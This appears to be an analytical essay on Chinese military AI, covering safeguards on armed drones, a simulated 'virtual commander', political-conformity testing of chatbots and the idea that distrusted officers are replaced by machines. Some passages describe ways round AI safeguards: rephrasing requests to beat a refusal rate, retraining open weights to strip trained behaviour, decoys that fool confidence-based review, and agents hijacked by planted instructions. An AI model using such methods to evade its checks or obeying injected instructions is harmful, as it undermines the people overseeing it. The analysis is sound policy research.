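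Engineers use the same vocabulary. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists "human in the loop" among its keywords. The review, from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, covers the large models behind chatbots. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model for command and control. In response to a sample question about how many steps a commander normally goes through to reach a decision, the model gives a list that begins with analysing the other side, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. Software that can list these steps may soon be able to perform most of them, so the division of labour has to be set by headquarters' rules rather than by the software's limits.

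The call for a human in the loop may also be less fixed than it sounds. Sheng and colleagues expect people to move from approving each step to supervising from outside, and finally perhaps to leaving the loop. People would then design the rules and act as the "final arbiter" (最终裁决者). This article and the one calling for a human in the loop appeared in the same newspaper less than three months apart.

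### The AI commander in Shijiazhuang

One Chinese project put an AI in supreme command, but only of simulated forces. *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, Chen's 2024 article in the South China Morning Post, reported that engineers at the PLA's National Defense University had built a "virtual commander" and kept it "strictly confined to a laboratory" in the northern city of Shijiazhuang. Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer, led the team at the university's Joint Operations College, where Rong and Hu also work.

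The team's own paper, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), appeared in the February 2025 issue of a Chinese journal on command, control and simulation. News reports date its publication to May 2024, so the journal probably released it online first.

The team wanted software that could stand in for a senior commander in war simulations. The PLA uses these simulations to test its plans for a war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and in a large one somebody has to decide what to do when the plan goes wrong. Casawi's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which retells Chen's report at length, says that the PLA has few senior commanders and that they have little time for war games. If a plan needed 500 runs and each run took two hours of a general's attention, he would spend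 1,000 hours on it. The simulated commanders in existing software could not replace him because, according to the paper's abstract, they were unable to make intelligent decisions.

Jia and colleagues based their substitute on the theory of *naturalistic decision-making*, which describes how experienced people decide under pressure. A fire chief or a general recognises that a situation resembles an earlier one, remembers what worked and adopts the first plan that seems good enough, usually without comparing every option. The virtual commander likewise searches its memory for comparable situations and selects a satisfactory plan.

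The engineers wanted their virtual general to be believable, so they gave it human limits. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, its memory has a fixed size, and when the memory is full, the general discards some of its knowledge. It starts with the personality of a calm, seasoned strategist who does not act on impulse, but the team can adjust this. EurAsian Times also describes "avatars" that imitate two famous generals, the daring Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao. In Casawi's fuller account, the two generals are only examples of how much commanders differ, so the avatars may be a misreading.

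In the war game, the virtual commander had complete authority over forces from every branch of the PLA. Casawi quotes the team as writing that the highest commander is "the sole core decision-making entity for the overall operation". The virtual commander made decisions without human intervention and learned from its victories and defeats. None of the news accounts mentions a virtual commissar or a Party committee. If the simulation had neither, the machine had more freedom than any human commander in the PLA, and its campaigns may have run faster than real ones would.

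Chen gives a political reason for the confinement. He writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and he cites the principle that the Party commands the gun, under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA. He does not name a regulation that contains the ban. The paper's abstract mentions neither the Party nor any confinement, and presents the virtual commander as a component for simulations. A program written to play a general in a war game has no real troops to command, so nobody needed to confine it. The political principle better explains why the engineers proposed no wider role for it.

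Confinement stops the program from giving orders to real soldiers, but its results can still influence the orders they receive. Suppose one of two plans for a landing wins 400 of 500 simulated campaigns and the other wins 250. The generals will probably choose the first, even if it won partly because of a quirk in how the virtual commander reacts to losses. They would still have full authority over the plan, but they would be relying on the program's results to choose it.

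### Approval before firing

Sheng and colleagues want people to check decisions at set points along the chain. They also propose that the system automatically stop and pass a case to a human when its confidence in its answer is low. A swarm attack would then require fewer officers to approve strikes, because they would review only the doubtful cases.

For example, suppose the software identifies 1,000 targets, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. It is wrong about 9 of the high-confidence targets and 30 of the low-confidence ones. An officer who reviews only the low-confidence targets, and does so perfectly, removes 30 of the 39 errors. Now suppose an enemy who understands what triggers a review builds decoys that cause 60 more high-confidence errors. The officer still reviews the same 100 targets and removes the same 30 errors, while 69 false targets go unchecked.

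Thin evidence suggests that approval before firing is not universal. Chen reported in 2024 that forward units, including drones and robot dogs, were getting more freedom to move and the power to fire, while humans kept command at headquarters. He names no specific unit or weapon. EurAsian Times, which covers the same research, describes the extra freedom of movement as a future development.

### Monitoring and emergency stops

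Sheng and colleagues propose AI-driven monitoring that automatically recognises when a weapon goes wrong after launch and isolates the affected part. This has to happen quickly because they fear that one failed node could spread its error through the network until the whole system collapsed. They would also arrange units in a mesh rather than a line, and separate sensing, deciding and striking into modules that different platforms can share, so that the loss of one does not disable the rest.

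An infected office computer can do little harm once it is offline, but an armed drone can still fire and can no longer receive an order to stop. Isolating a drone would therefore have to include a physical step, such as landing or disarming it. The monitor may also share the drones' blind spots if it was trained on the same data, and an enemy who captured it could ground the whole force by reporting healthy drones as faulty.

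An emergency stop lets a person end an attack that the monitor has missed. China has promised at the UN that humans will be able to suspend its weapons, and Kong and colleagues call for "emergency mechanisms", but they don't describe how one would work. The stop order has to reach the weapon, and either a foreign enemy or a Chinese officer could block it. For example, an officer who had turned his drones on the capital could switch off the receiver through which Beijing would recall them.

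Neither article names any unit that uses automatic isolation or any weapon with a tested emergency stop. Most armies would keep such details secret, so their absence from a newspaper is only weak evidence that no such units or weapons exist.

### Who answers for an error

Kong and colleagues ask the army to draw up ethical rules with clear red lines, and to define the responsibility of everyone involved in a machine's decision. Such rules work mainly by making people expect to answer for what they do. An engineer is less likely to hide a failure if he knows that investigators will read his test results, and an officer is more likely to check the map if he will have to explain his choice of area.

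Opaque software makes it hard to establish who is responsible, so Sheng and colleagues want systems that leave a traceable path from data to decision. After an attack on a friendly headquarters, a good record could show which version of the software was running, who set the limits and whether anyone overrode a warning. Inspectors looking for treason would value such a record because it could clear an innocent operator or expose a guilty one. But a record of each step does not necessarily explain why a neural network selected one target over another, and sometimes a drone will hit the wrong building even though everyone followed the rules.

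The army evidently has no published scheme for dividing this responsibility, since its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, was still publishing calls for one in August 2026. But the paper's contributors sometimes urge the army to "establish" things that already partly exist, so the army may have internal rules.

### When the link fails

An enemy would probably try to jam the PLA's drones, and could use its own uncrewed forces for some of the jamming. A July 2021 article in PLA Daily lists jamming, reconnaissance and strikes among the threats that such forces pose. Any safeguard that depends on a signal or on a person's attention is likely to be weakest in the middle of a battle.

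| Safeguard | Works without a link? | Works in a very fast fight? | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-grown chips and software | Yes | Yes | Poisoned data |
| Built-in limits | Yes | Yes | A faked position signal |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Habits learned after the test |
| Division of labour | Only for the machine's share | Only for the machine's share | Gradual handover of tasks |
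| Approval before firing | No, unless the operator is nearby | No | Confident errors |
| Monitoring and isolation | Only if the monitor is on board | Yes, if automatic | Errors the monitor shares |
| Emergency stop | No | Rarely | A receiver that someone has switched off |
| Rules on blame | Yes | Yes | Errors that are nobody's fault |

The safeguards that survive jamming mostly operate before launch or after the attack. The safeguards most likely to fail are those that let a person change his mind during the attack. This is a serious problem for China's promise that humans can suspend a weapon at any time, and for a Party that wants to control its forces throughout an operation.

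A timer offers a partial solution. Each signal from headquarters could renew a drone's permission to attack for a few minutes, and the drone would disarm itself if no new signal arrived. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone with a two-minute timer could fly 6 kilometres after its last contact before disarming, and one with a thirty-minute timer could fly 90. A short timer limits the damage a runaway drone can do, but an enemy could disarm a whole swarm with two-minute timers by jamming it for two minutes. Commanders would be tempted to set longer timers as the jamming got worse.

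Sheng and colleagues would rely more on rules stored on the drones. They say that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more it needs people to constrain it with rules and supervise it. Onboard rules still work when jamming cuts off remote supervision, but they can go out of date. If a ceasefire begins or the enemy moves its radars next to hospitals, headquarters has to send new rules over the same link that the enemy is trying to jam or spoof. Sealing the rules before launch protects them from tampering but also prevents the army from correcting them. If the army leaves a channel open for changes, it has to prevent unauthorized use, including by its own officers.

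## Building political obedience into language models

China's work on chatbots is the nearest public example of engineered loyalty. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to show that the chatbot won't produce text the Communist Party objects to, so Chinese engineers already know how to train and test software for political conformity. A stored map can keep a drone away from the capital, but this training is an attempt to instil something closer to a political view.

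### The rules for public chatbots

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator.

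Technical standards, rather than the measures themselves, set the pass marks. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes these standards as supporting documents. The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and an English version appeared in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which are themselves tested under the standard, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

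The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, and include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, "false and harmful information", terrorism and pornography. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. Many of these would be familiar to safety teams at American AI companies. But CSET notes that the draft of a companion standard for training data also defines safety to include censoring criticism of Party rule.

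### One chatbot's exam

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot. Before collecting training text from a website, its staff must check a random sample, and if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the site. If they check 1,000 pages of an overseas Chinese-language forum and mark 62 (6.2%) as unacceptable, the company cannot use even the forum's harmless pages. It can use an encyclopedia with 12 unacceptable pages in 1,000, but it must still filter the text with keywords, classification software or spot checks. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and staff must update it at least once a week.

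Next, the company trains the model to answer safely. People label example answers, and a reviewer must approve every label meant to improve safety. The standard suggests improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it. It also requires regular checks for backdoors.

The company then takes its samples and compares the results with the pass marks. The two refusal pass marks below come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), and the chatbot's scores are invented.

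| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | The chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,900 (97.5%) |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable | 98.6% |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 930 (93%) |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 291 (97%) |
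| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 (7%) |

The chatbot fails the last check because it refuses too many legitimate questions. These include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The engineers retrain it to answer more freely. On the next attempt it refuses only 12 of the 300 legitimate questions, but it also refuses only 286 of the 300 forbidden ones. Both results pass, though the second does so by just one question.

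A chatbot could meet the 90% mark for answers while answering many political questions unacceptably. The company draws its 1,000 test questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, which must include at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. If the bank holds exactly 2,000 questions and only the minimum on the first eight risks, 400 will cover those risks, and about 200 of these will appear in the test. The chatbot could fail half of those 200 and still score 90% if all its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test covers some of this gap, but the standard reserves refusal for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content.

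The GB/T prefix means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it supports the registration process, so a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble registering. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow such standards while rushing to release new models. The law behind these standards has become harsher. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a legal scholar writing in *Guangming Daily*, notes that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan on network operators whose neglect of their security duties has especially serious consequences. According to Zhang Linghan, who is listed among the standard's drafters, the amendment wrote the Party's leadership over cybersecurity into Article 3.

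### How the models answer

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared how Chinese and American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

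These differences could arise without deliberate political training, because a model that learns from a censored internet will have the same gaps. But the Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when questioned in English, where the training data should be more varied. This points to deliberate choices by the developers, though it doesn't show how much each cause contributes. The models in the study are also several generations old.

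The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It reported that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The department has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the centre's finding agrees with Pan and Xu's.

Political training of this kind is fairly easy to undo when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Its staff identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected 40,000 prompts that touched on them, and trained the model further on factual answers. That is a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of words and word fragments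 in a large model's original training. Perplexity tested its own product on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it answered freely and reasoned about as well as before.

The Chinese standard also requires protections outside the model. A service has to screen what users type and suspend people who keep entering illegal material, but these protections don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Beijing may not mind much what Americans do with a downloaded chatbot, but an army that trained political loyalty into its own models would have more reason to worry. Any insider with access to the weights, enough computing power and a few good engineers could train the loyalty out, and the altered model might behave normally until somebody asked it about politics.

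### Correct answers and obedient actions

A chatbot passes the test by giving acceptable answers to questions. Commanders need to know how a system will respond to orders, particularly strange or forged ones, and the standard doesn't test that.

A language model's political training doesn't help it tell a genuine order from a forged one. Suppose a brigade uses a model to turn orders into plans and send instructions to its drones. During a power struggle in Beijing, the model receives two messages within a minute. One comes from the theatre command and tells the brigade to stay in its barracks. The other claims to come from the Central Military Commission and orders the brigade into the capital to protect the Party from traitors. Both use flawless political language. Even if the model has passed every political test and can recite the Gutian resolution, it needs a way to verify the sender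 and a rule for what to do if a genuine sender has joined the plot. Political training could make things worse, because a model trained to defend the Party at all costs might be quicker to act on a forgery that appeals to this.

The training could help in cruder cases. If a mutinous officer asked the model to plan an attack on the leadership compound, it might refuse. But suppose the model refuses 95% of forbidden requests. If the officer tried ten phrasings, and each had an independent chance of success, he would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Calling the plan an exercise might improve his odds.

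Refusals can also block legitimate military requests. The civilian test allows a model to refuse up to 5% of legitimate questions, which is a nuisance in a chatbot. In the attack with 400 strike requests a minute, the same rate would block up to 20 legitimate requests every minute.

The American evaluation of DeepSeek shows that a model that repeats the Party's narratives can still follow a stranger's orders. Besides questioning the models, the testers used them as agents that carried out tasks with software, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents running on R1-0528, which the testers considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Nothing suggests that political training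 caused this weakness. DeepSeek's models also repeated the Party's narratives more readily than the American models did, but a military would care more about how easily they were hijacked.

The Party has had the same difficulty with people. Xu Caihou, one of the two generals who sold posts on a huge scale, had earlier run the department that taught the army political loyalty, and he presumably knew the right answers. The Party's other controls, such as inspection and separate reporting chains, exist partly because officers can say the right thing and do something else.

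A test of obedience would have to resemble a military exercise more than a written exam. Examiners could connect the model to a simulated command network and record how it responds to valid orders, forged orders, orders from a commander whom Beijing had dismissed an hour earlier, and a recall halfway through an attack. They would also have to vary the situations widely, since a model that has learned to pass specific tests can still fail in a crisis those tests didn't cover. The PLA may run such tests, but it hasn't published any.

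### Language models in the army

The best-known military model, ChatBIT, was based on an American one. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built it on an early version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company said it had not authorised the project. Meta had not built Llama to meet China's political requirements, so if ChatBIT's makers wanted a politically reliable model, they had to make it reliable themselves.

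PLA writers have since turned to DeepSeek, whose models are already trained to conform politically. The army may therefore get some political conformity without asking for it, then accidentally weaken it by retraining a model on military material.

No public rule requires the PLA to check its models. The standard defines a generative AI service as one offered "to the public", and the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to people in China. A model used only by brigade staffs would fall outside both. None of the organisations that drafted the standard belongs to the PLA. The PLA could have its own rules and would have good reason to classify them, which may be why the RAND survey found no article on the subject.

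In a July 2026 article for PLA Daily, Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua recommend building ethical limits into the base layer of the technology and setting safety and ethical standards early in development, so that AI always serves the national interest. They write about AI in general and warn about deepfakes and poisoned data, but don't discuss military models or propose a political test for them.

The civilian rules would also suit some military work poorly. An analyst who studies Taiwan needs a model trained on Taiwanese newspapers and politicians' speeches, but the 5% rule would presumably exclude many of these. The analyst also needs the model to summarise a text attacking the Party accurately instead of refusing. Models used for planning need less of this material, so the PLA could apply stricter political rules to them than to models used by analysts.

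### Chen Yixin's warning

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, calls it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. Chen lists six risks and puts political security first. He writes that hostile forces are using deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates him as saying that this poses "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

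The translator's introduction to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the danger as one to the Party's leadership and governing position. The translated passage on political risk uses more general terms, but the difference is small because political security in Chinese security doctrine means above all the security of the Party's rule. In Chen's account, the danger to that rule comes from enemies who use AI to turn people against the Party. A chatbot that passes the political tests will rarely write propaganda for them, so the tests do address the threat he describes.

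On military risk, Chen warns about falling behind and doesn't suggest that China's own military AI might disobey. In the Chinese text carried by the financial site JRJ (2026), he writes that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Citing the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, he says AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one.

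He comes closest to discussing a machine controlled by the wrong people in a remark about civilian software. Under the heading of espionage and leaks, he mentions "lobster" (龙虾), the nickname of an open-source AI agent that became hugely popular in China in the first half of 2026. He warns that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions such tools have on a user's device. The remedies that China Daily reports include a platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews, and more research on chips and software.

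Chinese regulators have begun to treat AI agents separately from chatbots. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved a plan to draft basic safety requirements for agents, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026), which calls the planned standard the world's first mandatory national one for agent safety. The corresponding standard for chatbots is only a recommendation.

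## Distrust of officers as a reason to rely on machines

On 18 May 1989, when pro-democracy protesters had filled Tiananmen Square, the Chinese army's leaders told Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, to take his troops into Beijing. He refused to lead them. A general who refuses an order is a harder problem for the Party than a language model that refuses a legitimate one, because engineers can retrain the model. Some analysts make the *substitution claim*, which is that rulers who fear officers like Xu will turn to machines, and that China's leaders already look to AI to make up for officers whose loyalty or competence they doubt.

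### The general who refused

Six hours of video from General Xu Qinxian's court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Until then, outsiders knew his story only in outline. The organisation's English transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), shows in detail what he objected to.

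Xu was in hospital with kidney stones when headquarters called. That afternoon, the leaders of the Beijing Military Region told him to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to arrive by 20 May. He asked what the "other weapons" on the list were and learned they were heavy machine guns. He said that the protests were a mass political movement and should be resolved politically. If the leadership had to use force, he said, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also wanted the Politburo, the government and the Central Military Commission to discuss the matter properly first. He told the court that the battle lines are clear in a war, but that in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together".

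The region's political commissar testified that Xu had also called it inappropriate to issue such an order in the Party's name. Saying so would have directly challenged the Party's absolute leadership, and Xu denied having said it.

His superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on. He phoned it to his commissar, Wang Fuyi, and added he could not command the operation himself. In court he said the unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling to take part. The army went ahead without him. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* puts the number of unarmed people killed on 3 and 4 June in the hundreds, or by some estimates in the thousands.

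The Party's system of shared command thus coped with Xu's refusal, since a second leader could take the order. But the refusal still embarrassed the Party, and prosecutors complained about foreign headlines and about leaflets in the square that called Xu a "Hero of Democracy". Armed drones would not have produced such a hero, but their software would have faced the difficulty Xu described of telling protesters from bystanders. If it couldn't, it would have fired on both or on neither, depending on its settings, and people in the chain of command might never have learned of the problem. Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* (2025) reports that Xu attributed his refusal to professional judgement as well as conscience. A ruler who replaces officers like him with machines also loses their warnings that an order may be a mistake.

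### From a doubtful officer to an obedient machine

The substitution claim has three steps:

1. A ruler doubts his officers. He may suspect that they belong to a rival faction, care more about their careers than about his orders, or would refuse to fire on civilians. He may also simply think they are bad at fighting wars.
2. A machine has no faction, career or conscience, and it can process more information than an inexperienced officer.
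3. The ruler therefore shifts judgments that officers used to make to machines.

Software takes over from officers only if it makes, or in practice settles, decisions that used to be theirs. A ruler can distrust his generals and buy thousands of drones without handing over any of those decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argues that autocracies find it "inherently attractive" to hand some military decisions to algorithms and rely less on humans because they "do not trust their people in the first place". Democracies have a different incentive, since AI can reduce the risk to their soldiers and the burden of war on their populations. Horowitz concludes that nearly every kind of government has reasons to want military AI. He describes the incentive for autocracies but names none that acted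 on it.

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gives a historical version of the same idea. When heavily trained armoured horsemen dominated war, autocracies had the advantage. Gunpowder then favoured mass armies, and a knight in his castle could no longer reliably put down a peasant revolt. If drones again let a few people defeat many, rulers may need less cooperation from everyone else. Stalin and Mao are large exceptions to this history, since they also commanded mass armies of riflemen, but the point about cooperation doesn't depend on the history.

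An officer with drones also needs fewer accomplices to stage a coup, so a force with fewer people is safer for the ruler only if he keeps control of it himself.

Machines can also be less useful against a lone refusal than deputies. Suppose a crackdown depends on 50 officers in key posts, and each has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). If drones cut the number of officers to five, it rises to about 90%. If the ruler instead keeps all 50 and gives each a deputy who is ready to take over, a post fails only if both men refuse, which happens once in 2,500 cases. The chance that every post has someone who obeys is then about 98%.

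When one officer refuses an order, a ruler can easily turn to a deputy, as when the commissar took Xu's order. Deputies help much less when refusals spread, because an officer who sees his colleagues refuse may join them. A ruler therefore has the most to gain from machines if he fears that much of his army would refuse at once.

### The purge of the high command

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who was responsible for planning operations as head of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the army with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin was the only one left of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. He had spent his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field.

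Lim argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, so the empty seats were probably a choice. The committee met in October and, according to ABC News, confirmed the earlier purges but left Zhang Shengmin as the commission's only member besides Xi. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 expulsions from the Party on 29 October, the day Zhang joined the Politburo. The purge was continuing under Zhang in mid-November, according to a New York Times report that Wright (2026) summarises in *China’s Military Purges Accelerate*.

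Many posts below the commission also lack a permanent holder. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key leadership positions are permanently filled and nearly half are held by interim officers. In August the broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, so Xi has begun to rebuild the leadership in some places.

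Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* interprets the purges more as a bid for absolute political control than as a campaign against corruption. The reasons for removing Zhang Youxia and Liu remain uncertain. Lim mentions a theory that they clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation because they thought the army couldn't learn to fight jointly on a political timetable. If so, Xi removed them for their professional advice, which he may have taken for disloyalty.

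Whatever his motive for removing so many operational commanders, Xi has accepted a loss of experience. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect the removals to reduce combat effectiveness, and doubt that the army is replacing the commanders with equally capable officers. They suspect the army may be choosing replacements for political loyalty. Distrust of officers' loyalty can therefore create a shortage of skill, which AI might help make up for even if nobody bought it for that purpose.

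### What Xi says about officers and machines

Xi was complaining about officers' competence long before the latest purge. Since the mid-2010s, military newspapers have repeated a slogan attributed to him, the "five incapables" (五个不会), which refers to some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Advocates of decision-support software promise help with nearly all of these tasks.

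Many of Xi's remedies, however, still aim to produce better or more obedient people. In 2026 he personally decided to put hundreds of officers through a ten-week ideology course, as Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *What goes on inside the 10-week ideology camp*. He would have had little reason to take so many officers away from their work for ten weeks if he had given up on them. The course may also have been a way to watch them, but watching them also assumes they will keep commanding troops.

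On 30 July 2026, Xi led a Politburo study session on modernising the armed forces. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) says he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system". At the same session, he demanded absolute Party leadership, political loyalty, a continued fight against corruption and better supervision of major projects.

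Xi spoke about both loyalty and modernisation, the two halves of the substitution claim, but he did not connect them in this speech, at least in Xinhua's account. He justified modernisation by combat capability, which he called its "ultimate objective". The passage on loyalty is weak evidence because a Party leader would include one in almost any speech about the army.

### What the army has asked to buy

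Purchasing records show what the PLA wants in more detail than speeches do. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

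Several of the requests concern command. One is for software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events", and another is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others are for tools that would gather news and social media posts to predict unrest and political tension. Most requests have small budgets and many set deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues read them as experiments. None is for a major weapon system. The records don't show whether a supplier delivered anything that works or whether any officer uses it.

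The PLA has continued to buy equipment for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which found procurement records for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA has also explored using Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and run agents. The procurement records confirm that the PLA wants language models in its headquarters, but they don't show who will make the final decisions there.

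### Two versions of the claim about China

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul based the best-known statement of the substitution claim on their procurement study. Their article *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, says that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and worry that it could not cope with a fast-moving conflict. The PLA may therefore be tempted to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps", the article adds. It warns that relying too much on computer analysis could lead the PLA to misread military or diplomatic signals.

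Their argument is mostly about skill, despite the phrase about trust. They say AI would help PLA leaders anticipate an enemy's movements and overcome their limited battlefield experience. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) also presents AI as a way to offset the army's lack of modern combat experience.

The PLA's purchases of decision-support systems are better documented than its motive for buying them. The procurement study's summary states that the PLA sees these systems as compensation for weaknesses in its officer corps, but the conclusions say only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. The only source cited for that sentence is Bresnick's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article by one of the three people who wrote the study. None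 of the requests quoted in the study mentions poor commanders. Bresnick may well be right about what Chinese leaders think, and the "five incapables" slogan supports him, but the 9,000 requests add little independent support for his explanation.

Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies makes a version of this argument about loyalty in her NBR chapter on the AI "command brain". She writes that if corruption continues to plague the army's senior ranks, its leaders "could seek" AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. Purges of senior officers have since continued, but there is no public sign yet that leaders have turned to AI command for that reason.

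Lim makes a stronger claim than the others about Xi's purposes. He treats the purges and the investment in AI as two responses to Xi's doubts about the army's competence, and suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to repair the damage done by his own political control. Lim doesn't expect this to work, partly because frightened officers may feed the machines false reports.

### Skill and loyalty call for different software

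A ruler who doubts his officers' skill can give them better tools. If a brigade commander plans badly, software can offer him three workable plans while he remains in command. But a ruler who doubts his officers' loyalty should hesitate to do this, because the software would also help a disloyal commander. Xu was an experienced general, and his superiors had no shortage of people who could plan a march into Beijing but needed someone willing to lead it.

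A ruler who wanted to protect himself against disloyal officers would have to move decisions away from them. For example, he could let headquarters in Beijing direct drones without going through the brigade, or build weapons that reject a local commander's orders during a political crisis. Most of the decision-support requests that Probasco and colleagues describe have more ordinary purposes, such as merging reports, recognising targets and predicting events. A system for controlling 80 aircraft from one place could help centralise command, but it could equally help an air force that is short of controllers.

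The Chinese evidence therefore fits doubts about officers' skill better than doubts about their loyalty. The purges are evidence against this reading, because they show that Xi worries a great deal about loyalty. But he seems to be using inspectors and political courses to secure loyalty, and training and software to make up for poor skill. This is an inference from public behaviour, and classified programmes could show it to be wrong.

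A ruler who used machines to bypass commanders would still have to trust the people who build and buy those machines. Jones and colleagues warn that corruption in China's defence industry may already have produced defective weapons and poor quality control. The army gets its AI through the same procurement system, or from private companies whose engineers the Party knows less well than it knows its generals. A bribed official who accepts faulty software could do more damage than one incompetent colonel, because hundreds of units might use that software.

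Horowitz, who studies how armies adopt technology, argues that AI for managing battles will require people who understand both operations and the software, and that the army will have to promote them. Xi would then need to trust a new group of influential officers. Established officers may also resist the change. Horowitz gives the example of the US Air Force, where fighter pilots hold the highest status and the service has been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. The purge may have weakened such resistance in China by removing senior officers who could have defended the old ways, though there is no evidence that Xi intended this.

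### Software that watches soldiers

Xi could also use AI to find out which officers to trust. Some of the requests in the procurement study are for surveillance, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may be watching its own soldiers to counter threats from inside. One request is for "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on how many dangerous websites they have registered on and how dangerous those sites are. Another is for screening the online activity of thousands of people across popular Chinese apps for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which let people in China reach blocked foreign websites. A third is for recovering deleted material from phones and searching payment records for signs of gambling.

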